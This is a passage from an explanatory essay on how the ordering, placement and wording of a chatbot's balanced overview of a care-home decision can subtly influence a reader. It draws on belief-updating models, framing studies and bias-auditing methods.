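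Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992 is an attempt to explain when each happens. Readers start from a current belief and adjust it as each new item arrives. If *S*<sub>*k*</sub> is the belief after item *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

*S*<sub>*k*</sub> = *S*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>[*s*<sub>*k*</sub> − *R*].

Here *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is the strength of the item, *R* is the reference point the reader measures it against, and *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight she gives the adjustment. For items that count for or against a conclusion, *R* is 0, so favourable items have positive strength and unfavourable ones negative.

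The order effect arises because the weight people give new evidence depends on their current belief. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata) explains that the stronger a belief is, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues) describes this as anchoring on the current position, where the same contrary evidence pulls a higher anchor down further.

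Suppose the daughter is undecided, so her belief that her father should move is 0.5. She reads one consideration for the move, with strength +0.6, and one against, with strength −0.6. Her sensitivity to evidence is 0.5. A consideration for the move then has weight 0.5 × (1 − *S*), and one against has weight 0.5 × *S*, where *S* is her belief just before she reads the consideration.

If the consideration for the move comes first, its weight is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and her belief rises by 0.25 × 0.6 to 0.65. The weight of the consideration against is now 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325, and her belief falls by 0.325 × 0.6 to 0.455. In the opposite order, her belief falls to 0.35 and then rises to 0.545. She therefore ends up slightly for or slightly against the move, depending on which consideration comes last.

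The difference of 0.09 has a simple source. Each favourable item closes a fixed fraction of the distance between her belief and 1, and each unfavourable item removes a fixed fraction of the belief itself. Both fractions here are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If we call them *a* and *b*, a little algebra shows that the gap between the two orders is always

*a* × *b*,

whatever her belief was at the start. Two strong considerations therefore produce a large order effect, and two weak ones hardly any. If every item points the same way, order makes no difference at all.

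*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. When the evidence conflicted, participants showed a recency effect, which grew as the conflicting items moved further apart in value. The effect persisted after training partly meant to help them understand the task.

The model can also produce primacy, for example through fatigue. If the daughter begins to skim after the first consideration and her sensitivity drops from 0.5 to 0.2, she ends at 0.572 when the reason for moving comes first and at 0.428 when it comes second. With these numbers, the effect switches from recency to primacy once her sensitivity falls by a little under a quarter. Order could therefore favour the first consideration in a long overview and the last in a short one.

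Primacy can also depend on when people judge. According to Qiao and Lagnado, Hogarth and Einhorn predict recency when people revise their judgment after every item, and primacy when they judge short, simple material once at the end. For complex material, Hogarth and Einhorn predict recency in both cases, because people who cannot hold everything in mind rely on the latest items.

The writer of an overview therefore can't be sure whether the first or the last considerations will have more influence. The daughter reads a short text and judges it at the end, which suggests primacy, but her problem is complicated, which suggests recency.

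Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people the summary of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for murdering her two sons were later quashed. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either set first. Those who rated the probability of guilt after every piece gave an average final rating of 67 per cent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 per cent when the defence's did. Among those who gave a rating only after each complete set, the order made no detectable difference.

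In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. Their final ratings were 61 per cent with the prosecution last and 55 per cent with the defence last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recency therefore seems to have an effect only when people judge the later items one at a time. But each order had only about 40 to 50 readers, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

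Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines such estimates and gives the same result in any order if the estimates stay the same. Participants' step-by-step ratings stayed close to what the rule gave for their own estimates, but the order still mattered. Either an argument seemed stronger or weaker depending on what came before it, or small departures from the rule added up.

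Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that a finished overview is less prone to recency effects than a conversation. If the daughter asks for reasons one at a time and judges after each, the last reason before she closes the chat may count for most. In Tennant and colleagues' scripted conversations, the models' advice also tended to follow the latest reason, so in a long chat both she and the model could favor it.

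### Position on a search page

An overview often appears at the top of search results, and that position may affect its influence. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to stress only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

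After viewing a page of results, participants rated a practice, such as drinking raw milk, on a 6-point scale. Compared with a page that had no summary, a summary of benefits raised the average rating by 0.38 points and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.40. The summaries contained only information already in the results, so this is a case of emphasis framing.

Placement had a smaller effect. Moving the summary from the middle to the top shifted attitudes a further 0.15 points towards the benefits (*d* = 0.10) or 0.26 points towards the harms (*d* = 0.17). The two shifts were statistically significant together, but only the shift towards the harms was significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on whether participants intended to consume the product or supported restrictions on it. Xu and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of *d* = 0.20 or more, so it could have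 missed effects on intentions as small as those on attitudes.

Participants found the summary equally useful and trustworthy in both positions, so their opinion of it would not have helped them notice its position's influence. The researchers did not ask them whether the position had influenced them.

These summaries were one-sided and participants could not click on the results, so the study shows what happens when a slanted text moves up a page, but not what happens when a writer moves one reason up within a balanced text. In a balanced text, too, a reason's position may matter much less than whether it is included at all.

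Older research on search rankings reported much larger effects. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants researched two candidates on a mock search engine that put pages favouring one of them at the top. Support for the favoured candidate grew by 20 per cent or more. That figure is relative, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 counts as 20 per cent.

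Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues replicated the effect in 2017 with 3,600 people. Warnings about biased rankings reduced it, but it disappeared only when pages favouring each candidate alternated in the rankings.

A later experiment by Draws and colleagues (2021), *This Is Not What We Ordered*, points to a different explanation. They showed people with mild opinions on debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied only how strongly the ranking favoured one side. The ranking made no difference to how much people's attitudes changed. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they had read.

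If that is right, search rankings influence people largely through selection. People open the top few pages and skip the rest, so whoever sets the ranking chooses what they read. A 150-word overview doesn't have this problem, because most readers will see all of it. A long one might, especially if the chatbot shows the first lines and hides the rest behind a button. The writer should then make sure the visible part is balanced on its own.

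### Remedies

Telling readers to think harder is unlikely to work, given the results with philosophers and trained participants. There is better evidence for changing the layout. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment with an interface that rearranged documents to create an order bias in the opposite direction. The order effect disappeared with this interface but remained with an ordinary one and with one designed to correct for anchoring.

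The simplest rule for an overview is a fixed order that the writer states, such as "reasons for the move first, then reasons against". Readers can see that nobody chose the order to suit a conclusion in their case. However, the rule always puts the reasons against the move last. The order also depends on how the question is put, so if the daughter asks whether her father should stay at home, the reasons against the move come first.

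Chronological order looks more natural, but it also slants the overview. When an overview recounts how the father forgets his tablets, then burns a pan, then wanders into the street, the care home seems like the next step. Qiao and Lagnado cite earlier work by Pennington and Hastie in which evidence arranged as a story influenced jurors differently from evidence arranged by issue.

Alternation is a better fixed rule, and the belief-adjustment model gives some idea of how much it helps. Suppose the overview has three considerations for the move and three against, all as strong as in the earlier example, and the daughter again starts undecided.

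| Arrangement | Belief if a reason for moving opens | Belief if a reason against opens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from one side, then three from the other | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Strict alternation | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| A, B, B, A, A, B, where A is the opening side | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

These figures apply if she revises her belief after every consideration. If she judges only at the end, as Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest she might, order may matter much less and alternating would help little. It would also do little harm, beyond making the text somewhat choppy.

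A chatbot can also randomize the order for each user. In the earlier overview with one consideration on each side, half the readers who start at 0.5 then end at 0.455 and half at 0.545. The average stays at exactly 0.5, so random ordering removes the overall push. But each reader still moves by 0.045, as far as a fixed order would have moved her.

The order of the considerations can decide which side a nearly undecided reader takes. In the model, anyone whose starting belief lies between about 0.41 and 0.59 ends up on whichever side was presented last. If starting beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 41 per cent of readers would end up in favour of moving a parent when the case against came last, and 59 per cent when the case for came last. A random order would leave 50 per cent in favour, but chance would decide which way about 18 per cent of readers leaned.

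Whether a random order is an improvement depends on what is at stake. On a question of public policy, a chatbot with millions of users could shift opinion by always putting one side last, and a random order prevents this. But it makes no difference to the father that other people's daughters got the opposite order. A program should also pick the random order, because a model asked to pick it may open with the same side most of the time.

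A side-by-side layout puts the reasons for moving in one column and the reasons against in the other. Readers can go back and forth between them, and neither side comes last on the page. But readers of English usually start on the left, and on a phone the columns may collapse into a single list with the left column on top. Setting reasons in rows also encourages readers to match ones that don't correspond, such as her sleep and his forty years in the house. The idea that columns weaken order effects in moral overviews is only a guess.

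A closing recap could remind the reader of the early considerations before they decide, but it can also bias them, because it is the last thing they read. In the model, an overview that gives the reason for moving and then the reason against leaves the daughter at 0.455. A recap that repeats both reasons at full strength in the same order lowers this to 0.433. Repeating them in reverse order instead brings her to 0.523, so she leans toward moving by about half as much as she had leaned against it. The model treats a repeated reason as new evidence, which a careful reader would not do, so a real recap should have a weaker effect. Even so, a writer who adds one should reverse the order and keep it brief. A recap can also leave out a consideration, as "his wishes against his safety" leaves out the daughter's health.

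For the care-home question, the writer could let a program choose which side goes first, then alternate between the sides and, if the overview is long, end with a recap in reverse order. She would still have to read it through, because some considerations depend on others. For example, the daughter's promise makes little sense until the reader knows that her father wants to stay.

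## Wording the considerations

After ordering the considerations, the writer has to word each one. Some choices of wording leave the facts unchanged. She can say that ten men in a hundred have a serious fall, or that ninety do not. Psychologists have paid most attention to this kind of choice, called equivalence framing, because a change in judgment looks like a plain mistake when only the words differ. A strong verb or an extra clause also changes the emphasis.

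### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

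| Programme | Chosen when the text counted lives saved | Chosen when the text counted deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome | 72% | 22% |
| Gamble | 28% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving *n* people is the square root of *n*. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5/3, or 8.2, so the certain programme is preferred. If the value of *n* deaths is minus the square root of *n*, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble is preferred. The square root is only an example, but any curve of that general shape favours the same choices.

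The theory also holds that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, so a difference between two options seems bigger when described as a drawback of one than as an advantage of the other. The daughter might read in an overview that her father would have company in the care home, or that he goes without company for most of the day where he is now. The second wording should push her harder towards the move.

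Writers face a similar choice when they describe risk. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that would cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People liked it less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains. Suppose half of the father's risk of harm arises at night and a night carer would remove that half. An overview could accurately say that the carer would halve his risk or that she would end the danger at night, and the second version would probably make hiring her sound more appealing.

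Philosophical training doesn't seem to make people less affected by wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that changes in wording and order influenced philosophers as much as other academics.

### How much rewording changes moral judgments

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Researchers described the same options positively to some people and negatively to others, or showed the same people both versions. When each group saw only one version, the average effect was *d* = 0.50.

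That is probably too high. Few small studies with weak effects had been published, and a large cluster of results sat right at the threshold of statistical significance. To estimate the average with the missing studies included, the researchers added 93 hypothetical results, which lowered it to 0.22. The true effect is uncertain because this correction depends on a guess about the missing studies.

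It is also uncertain how far the result applies to overviews. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or a variant of it, such as the same choice with a different catastrophe. The original problem produced a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than everything else (0.46). Only 25 results came from scenarios with no lives at stake, and their effect of 0.43 was not reliably different from the 0.51 for the others. The daughter's question does fall within the scope of the analysis, however, because McDonald and colleagues excluded medical decisions that people make for themselves but included those they make for somebody else.

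An effect size does not show how many people would have judged differently under the other wording. Demaree-Cotton (2016) tried to estimate this in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* If 90 per cent of people call an act right under one description and 20 per cent do under another, she infers that 70 in 100 would have changed their answer with the description. By this method, an average of 80 per cent of judgments in the published studies she examined would have stayed the same. She thinks this is probably reliable enough for people to trust a moral intuition unless they have a reason to doubt it.

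Her figure is less reassuring about wording than it looks, because most of the studies in her table changed the order of cases. The four that changed the wording replaced a character called Jim or John with "you", and in those studies only 66 to 75 per cent of judgments stayed the same. She left out the disease problem because it asks people what they would choose rather than what is right. The same objection applies to much of the evidence that McDonald and colleagues pooled.

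They reject her arithmetic because the gap between two groups does not measure the chance that one person's judgment depends on the wording. One reason is that the gap shows only the net change. If a new description would lead 25 people in 100 to approve of an act and 5 to stop approving, the gap is 20 points, but 30 judgments depended on the description. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, avoided the problem by testing the same people under different framings. They concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger.

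*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out that rewording can also weaken a judgment without reversing it. A daughter who still favours keeping her father at home, but less firmly than before, may change her mind when she reads the next consideration.

Wording might affect the daughter less than it affects a student in an experiment, because she has strong attitudes and a personal stake in the matter. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing had little or no effect on such people. But an overview contains many wordings, which could make the effect on her larger. If five of them each had an independent one-in-five chance of deciding her judgment, the chance that at least one did would be 67 per cent. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry and replies that nobody had yet studied how several frames combine. The frames might also cancel out if the writer's wording leans in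 no consistent direction.

### What readers learn from a choice of words

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that two descriptions with the same literal content can give the reader different information, contrary to the usual reading of these results. They call two frames information-equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Most ordinary pairs of frames don't meet this condition.

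People tend to call a glass half full if it was empty before and half empty if it was full. Listeners know this and can work out from the description whether the glass used to be full or empty, according to *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (2009). McKenzie and Nelson developed this idea in 2003. Speakers choose the description that stands out against a reference point, usually the earlier state or what they expected. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, add that speakers prefer to name whichever part is larger or growing.

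So if a doctor tells the daughter that ninety men in a hundred avoid a serious fall, she may reasonably infer that he thinks the figure is better than one might fear. A doctor who mentions the ten who fall probably thinks it is worse. Comparisons can also imply advice. *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* treats "A is cheaper than B" as implicitly recommending A, and "B is more expensive than A" as implicitly advising against B. An overview that calls residential care more expensive than staying at home therefore implicitly advises against residential care, while one that calls staying at home cheaper implicitly recommends staying at home.

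Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether such inferences explain a framing effect in grammar. The sentence "girls do just as well as boys at math" makes boys the standard. In the first of two experiments, 597 Americans read a short report that girls and boys had performed equally well, with either girls or boys as the standard, then chose which sex was naturally better at math.

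Participants also named the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among the 29 per cent who did not mention the comparison, 77 per cent chose boys when boys were the standard, compared with 35 per cent when girls were. The gap was smaller among those who did mention it, at 51 against 29 per cent. The researchers also found that people who were better at inferring a speaker's opinion from this kind of sentence were more likely to choose whichever group the report had used as the standard. Because the framing effect came partly from this skill, it is hard to describe as a lapse of reason.

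In the care-home case, "residential care can be as good as care at home" treats care at home as the standard, and swapping the two makes residential care the standard. The daughter would probably accept either version as even-handed, since people in earlier research rated such statements as fairly egalitarian when asked directly.

McDonald and colleagues answer that this objection needs checking case by case and would not change the size of the effects they measured. For a moral overview, it matters less whether the reader is rational. If she correctly infers a recommendation from the wording, as the information account suggests, her response is reasonable, but the overview contains a verdict that its writer has not declared, which makes the text harder to excuse.

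Wording is easiest to fix when it involves numbers, because the writer can give both figures and say that of a hundred men like him, about ten have a serious fall within a year and ninety do not. The writer still has to choose which figure to put first, but the reader sees both.

### When the speaker is a model

The information account assumes that a speaker has a view and chooses words that reflect it. A chatbot's wording may reflect no view about the father. The model might write "ninety in a hundred" because people who write about falls usually phrase it that way, or because the daughter's message was hopeful. It might write "ten in a hundred" if she asked again.

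Suppose that human advisers who think the risk is low mention the ninety 80 per cent of the time, and that those who think it is high do so 30 per cent of the time. A daughter who thinks the two kinds of adviser equally likely hears about the ninety. By Bayes' rule, the chance that her adviser thinks the risk is low is now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent. If a chatbot mentions the ninety 60 per cent of the time whatever the risk, its choice is no evidence about the risk, and she should stay at 50 per cent. If she treated the chatbot like a human adviser, its habit of phrasing would wrongly raise her estimate by 23 points. The figures are invented, but the mistake doesn't depend on them.

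People can stop drawing these inferences when they have a reason to. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) had 73 pairs of students play a guessing game in which one student chose between equivalent descriptions and the other tried to infer what lay behind the choice. While both students scored for a correct guess, the descriptions were informative and the guessers used them. When the game changed so that the first student scored only if the second guessed wrong, the choice stopped being informative and the guessers stopped relying on it.

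Those guessers knew the rules and saw after each round whether they had been right. The daughter is not playing against the chatbot and gets no feedback, and nothing in a fluent paragraph would alert her that the phrasing means less than it would from a person. She would probably keep inferring unstated meaning from the wording, though the experiment involved no chatbots and so cannot confirm this.

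A model's wording can also lean consistently in one direction. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the first ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote as a historian and teacher, from a liberal viewpoint or from a conservative one. All were factually accurate. The study came close to the working test of influence because it compared two kinds of text that nobody had written to persuade, the Wikipedia summaries and those GPT-4o wrote as a historian and teacher. Participants then rated their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

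| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size *d* against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summary had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. In further checks, GPT-4o also tended to write liberal summaries of other events of this kind, even without the instruction to write as a historian.

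The effect of the ordinary summary is the least certain of the three. When the researchers analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect. The liberal framing shifted all three groups by about 0.2 points on the scale, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

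Most readers probably knew little about either event, so they had few opinions to set against the summary, whereas the daughter knows her father far better than any chatbot does. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experiment measured political opinions, which may not shift in the same way as a judgment about one man's care. The summaries could also differ in what they mentioned, so the experiment does not separate the effect of wording from that of selection. Wikipedia, the comparison text, may have its own lean, so the result shows a difference between the two sources but not which was closer to neutral.

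### Seven choices in the care-home overview

Each draft line below could appear in an overview that gives no verdict, and most readers would let it pass.

| Choice | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns and verbs | Residential care would mean uprooting him. | Residential care would mean leaving the house where he has lived for forty years. |
| Attribution | Some argue that promises should be kept. He is not safe alone at night. | You promised him that he could stay. He is not safe alone at night. |
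| Person or principle | A neighbour found him in the street in his slippers. On the other side is the principle of autonomy. | A neighbour found him in the street in his slippers. On the other side, he has asked to stay since before his diagnosis. |
| Grammatical agent | You would be taking him out of his home. | He would leave his home, and you would make the arrangements. |
| Length | At home he could fall, leave a pan on the stove, miss his tablets or go out at night with nobody to see him. He would rather stay. | At home he could fall or come to harm at night. He wants to stay in the house he knows. |
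| Rebuttal | He wants to stay, but dementia affects his judgment. Residential care would be safer. | He wants to stay, though dementia may affect his judgment. Residential care would be safer, though he may not settle there. |
| Closing sentence | Whatever you decide, you cannot look after him if you are exhausted. | Nobody can tell yet whether he would settle there, or how long the present arrangement can last. |

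**Nouns and verbs.** Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were readier to divert the runaway trolley when the question was worded in terms of saving the five rather than killing the one, although everyone knew that five would live and one would die. "Uprooting" similarly describes the move by its worst aspect. A neutral word isn't always available, and even "residential care" describes a building by what its owners hope to provide. The writer can check a word by considering whether both the brother, who opposes the move, and a relative who favours it would accept the word. If they would not, a plain description ("a place with staff on duty all night") is usually safer than a name.

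**Attribution.** On the information account, readers take "some argue" as a sign that the writer has doubts. The draft uses it for the promise but states the danger as plain fact, so the promise sounds like somebody's opinion. It is also a fact that she made the promise, though people can dispute how far it binds her now that his condition has changed. Attribution is useful for disputed claims, especially if it names the person ("your brother thinks the fees are too high"). Putting "some argue" in front of everything would be no better, because it would make the burning pan sound like a matter of opinion.

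**Person or principle.** A description of a man in his slippers on a winter night arouses more feeling than the word "autonomy". In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) tested how much emotion affects an argument's power to convince. They collected 250 pairs of English and German arguments. The two arguments in each pair defended the same position on the same topic, one with emotion and one without. GPT-4o then made the emotional argument calmer and the calm one more emotional. Checkers rated a sample of the rewrites as very close in content to the originals, averaging 4.5 out of 5. Readers compared how convincing the two arguments in each pair were, before and after the rewriting.

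The change in emotion made no difference to which argument people found more convincing in 54 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the collection. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an online portal, it helped and hurt equally often. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, more emotion made an argument less convincing in 30 per cent of comparisons and more convincing in 14 per cent, perhaps because those topics call for factual evidence.

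Some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, since the readers of a pair rarely all agreed. The study also measured how convincing an argument seemed, not whether anyone changed position. But it is evidence against assuming that vivid wording is always more convincing. The care-home question involves health and money, as the German collection did, and a reader who notices that the overview is worded to sway her feelings may discount it.

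Chen and Eger also asked eleven language models to make the same comparisons. The models' judgments resembled people's on average but predicted particular human judgments little better than chance, so a chatbot is poor at predicting how a particular reader will respond to its wording.

The remedy is to make both sides equally concrete. Leaving out the slippers would lose information, because they show that he did not know where he was or what the weather was like. Some feelings, such as his fear of losing the house, are also considerations in their own right.

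**Grammatical agent.** "You would be taking him out of his home" makes the daughter do something to her father. In the revision he acts, and she only helps. The four rewordings in Demaree-Cotton's table give an idea of how much this can matter. In one dilemma, the only way to save a group of captives is to shoot one of them. Among people without philosophical training, 19 per cent thought there was a duty to shoot when the person deciding was "you", and 53 per cent did when it was a man called Jim. Among philosophers the difference was reversed, at 36 and 9 per cent, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

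Demaree-Cotton doubts that these are framing effects. People know their own motives and abilities but not Jim's, so the two versions may differ in ways that matter morally. That argument doesn't apply here, because the daughter would arrange the move whichever sentence she reads. But the revision has another fault, because "he would leave" suggests that he agrees to go. If he refuses, the accurate sentence has her as its subject.

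**Length.** The draft uses 24 words on the dangers and four on his wish to stay. Sometimes a consideration needs more words, since a trial stay takes longer to explain than a fee. The writer can check whether each extra phrase adds a fact that could change the decision. If the overview needs all four dangers, she should be as specific about the case for staying, including the forty years, the neighbour who knows him and the routine he can still manage alone.

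**Rebuttal.** Rebutting only one side's reasons is easy to miss as a source of bias, because each rebuttal is a fair point. In the earlier table, keeping the three heaviest considerations on each side left a lean of 2 towards moving. If the remark about dementia leads the daughter to discount her father's wish by a third, from 9 to 6, the lean grows to 5, even though the overview still has three reasons on each side. The writer can rebut both sides or neither, but the rebuttals should be comparable in strength. "Though the food may not suit him" would not balance a doubt about whether he understands his own situation.

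The choice of conjunction can also favor one consideration. "He wants to stay, but he is not safe" and "he is not safe, but he wants to stay" contain the same two facts, and in ordinary English the speaker gives more weight to the clause after "but". Replacing "but" with "and" removes most of this emphasis.

**Closing sentence.** Chatbots tend to end on a kind remark. The one in the draft is true, and many exhausted carers need to hear it, but at the end of an overview it works as advice to move him. Ending on "Remember that this is his home" would work as advice against moving him. The revision ends on two unknowns, one counting against the move and the other against leaving things as they are. A kind remark can go at the beginning, where the daughter is less likely to take it for a conclusion.

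## Testing an overview for hidden influence

A writer can apply every remedy for selection, order and wording and still not know whether her overview influences readers, so somebody has to test it. An auditor, who may work for the developer or a consumer group, can count what a model's overviews contain, compare its answers to paired prompts, ask readers which way a text leans, and run an experiment. Only the experiment measures influence, but it needs hundreds or thousands of readers. The other checks are easier and should come first, because they show which features are worth testing in an experiment.

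### Many overviews for each question

A chatbot writes a new overview each time someone asks the daughter's question. If one of them opens with the burning pan, that could be the model's habit or chance. The auditor therefore sends the question many times, each time in a new conversation. If a share *p* of the model's overviews has some feature, the share in a sample of *n* overviews will typically differ from *p* by about one standard error, which is

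√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If half of all overviews have a feature, the standard error of its estimated frequency is 16 percentage points with a sample of 10 overviews, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400.

Suppose that 68 of 100 overviews open with a reason for moving the father. The standard error is 5, so this result is 3.6 standard errors from an even split. If the true split were even, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The model's true share probably lies between 59 and 77 per cent.

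Wingate and colleagues asked each question only once because informal experiments had suggested that mentions of religion vary little between runs. That is reasonable for an average over 150 questions, but one run is weak evidence about any single question.

A hundred answers to one wording of a question also show only how the model responds to that wording. Asking ten wordings ten times each is more informative, and so is asking about other families. The auditor should choose the main measures in advance, because testing 20 unrelated features at the usual 5 per cent level will produce one false alarm on average.

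### Counting what each overview contains

Coverage is the share of a reference list that an overview mentions. If an independently drawn-up list has five reasons for moving and five against, an overview that mentions three from each side has a coverage of 0.6. An overview that mentions all five reasons for moving and one against has the same coverage, so the auditor should also calculate coverage for each side.

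Balance compares the two sides within the text. If *F* is the number of considerations for the move and *A* the number against, balance is

(*F* − *A*)/(*F* + *A*).

The balance runs from −1, when everything counts against the move, to 1, when everything counts for it. The auditor can put word counts into the same formula. An overview that spends 24 words on the dangers at home and four on the father's wish to stay has a balance of 0.71 by words. Counted by considerations, the balance is 0.6 if the coder treats the four dangers as separate reasons, and 0 if she treats them all as one reason, his safety. She has to choose that rule before she sees the texts.

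The average balance over many overviews can be zero even when every overview is lopsided, for example if half score 0.5 and half score −0.5. The auditor should therefore also report the average size of the imbalance, ignoring its direction.

Coverage can also mislead when it is pooled across many overviews. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), a study of book reviews, grouped the topics that human reviewers raised and counted the groups that appeared at least once in a model's reviews. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of the topics when it wrote as a series of different personas, although all the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives. A consideration that appears in one overview in ten will almost certainly appear somewhere among a hundred, but nine in ten readers won't see it. Tests for hidden influence should therefore measure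 coverage within each overview.

A model could also raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible, however little support they have. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such measures, therefore pairs coverage with validity, meaning that people support the listed views or regard them as defensible. It also recommends removing duplicates, so that paraphrases of one position do not count as several.

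An overview can cover many viewpoints and still be unbalanced, so an auditor needs to measure both coverage and neutrality. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a result by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found a moderate negative correlation between models' scores for viewpoint coverage and political neutrality.

Wording is harder to count. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of texts with the framing of models' summaries of them. Most of the models, which are now old, changed the framing in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. An auditor can adapt this method to an overview, which has no source text, by writing a plain version of each consideration and having coders mark whether the model's version sounds more favourable, less favourable or the same.

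### Reversing the direction of the prompt

Counts alone can't show whether an overview is lopsided because of the model or because the case itself favours one side. If 68 of 100 overviews open with reasons for moving, the model may habitually put those reasons first, or the father may really be in danger. Paired prompts help because they differ in only one feature. For example, an auditor can change the daughter to a son and keep everything else the same. If the overviews for the son give less space to the carer's exhaustion, the father's condition can't explain the difference.

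The most informative pairs push in opposite directions. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B. Typical cues were a survey result or a user's stated preference. The researchers tested five model families, with and without reasoning, on three sets of questions.

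| Set of questions | Average shift from a cue | Shift from running the same prompts again |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two groups to save from death | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Questions that test for stereotypes about age and wealth | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

The last column shows how much of a shift ordinary randomness could explain, so it matters as much as the one before it. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 picked one group 47 per cent of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about whom "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour changed that to 2 or 95 per cent, depending on which group the sentence favoured.

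Reversing the cue can also reveal that a model yields more easily one way than the other. Blandfort and colleagues measure a model's steerability towards an option by the change in its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the option divided by the chance of not choosing it. The asymmetry is the difference between the two steerabilities,

*s*(B) − *s*(A).

The same measure could work for overviews. Suppose half of a model's overviews give more words to moving the father than to his staying. If the daughter mentions that her husband favours the move, 70 per cent give more words to moving. If she mentions that he opposes it, 55 per cent give more words to staying. The steerability is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 towards moving and log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 towards staying. The model looks neutral without a cue, but mentioning that the husband favours the move has about four times as much effect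 on this measure as mentioning that he opposes it.

Blandfort and colleagues found this kind of asymmetry in 44.4 per cent of the neutral-looking cases about saving lives and 39.3 per cent of those about stereotypes. After correcting for the large number of tests, they found it in 43.0 and 28.6 per cent. In the everyday dilemmas, which are closest to the daughter's question, the figure was 8.8 per cent, or 3.4 after the correction. Neutrality was harder to define in these dilemmas because the two options stood for different values rather than interchangeable groups.

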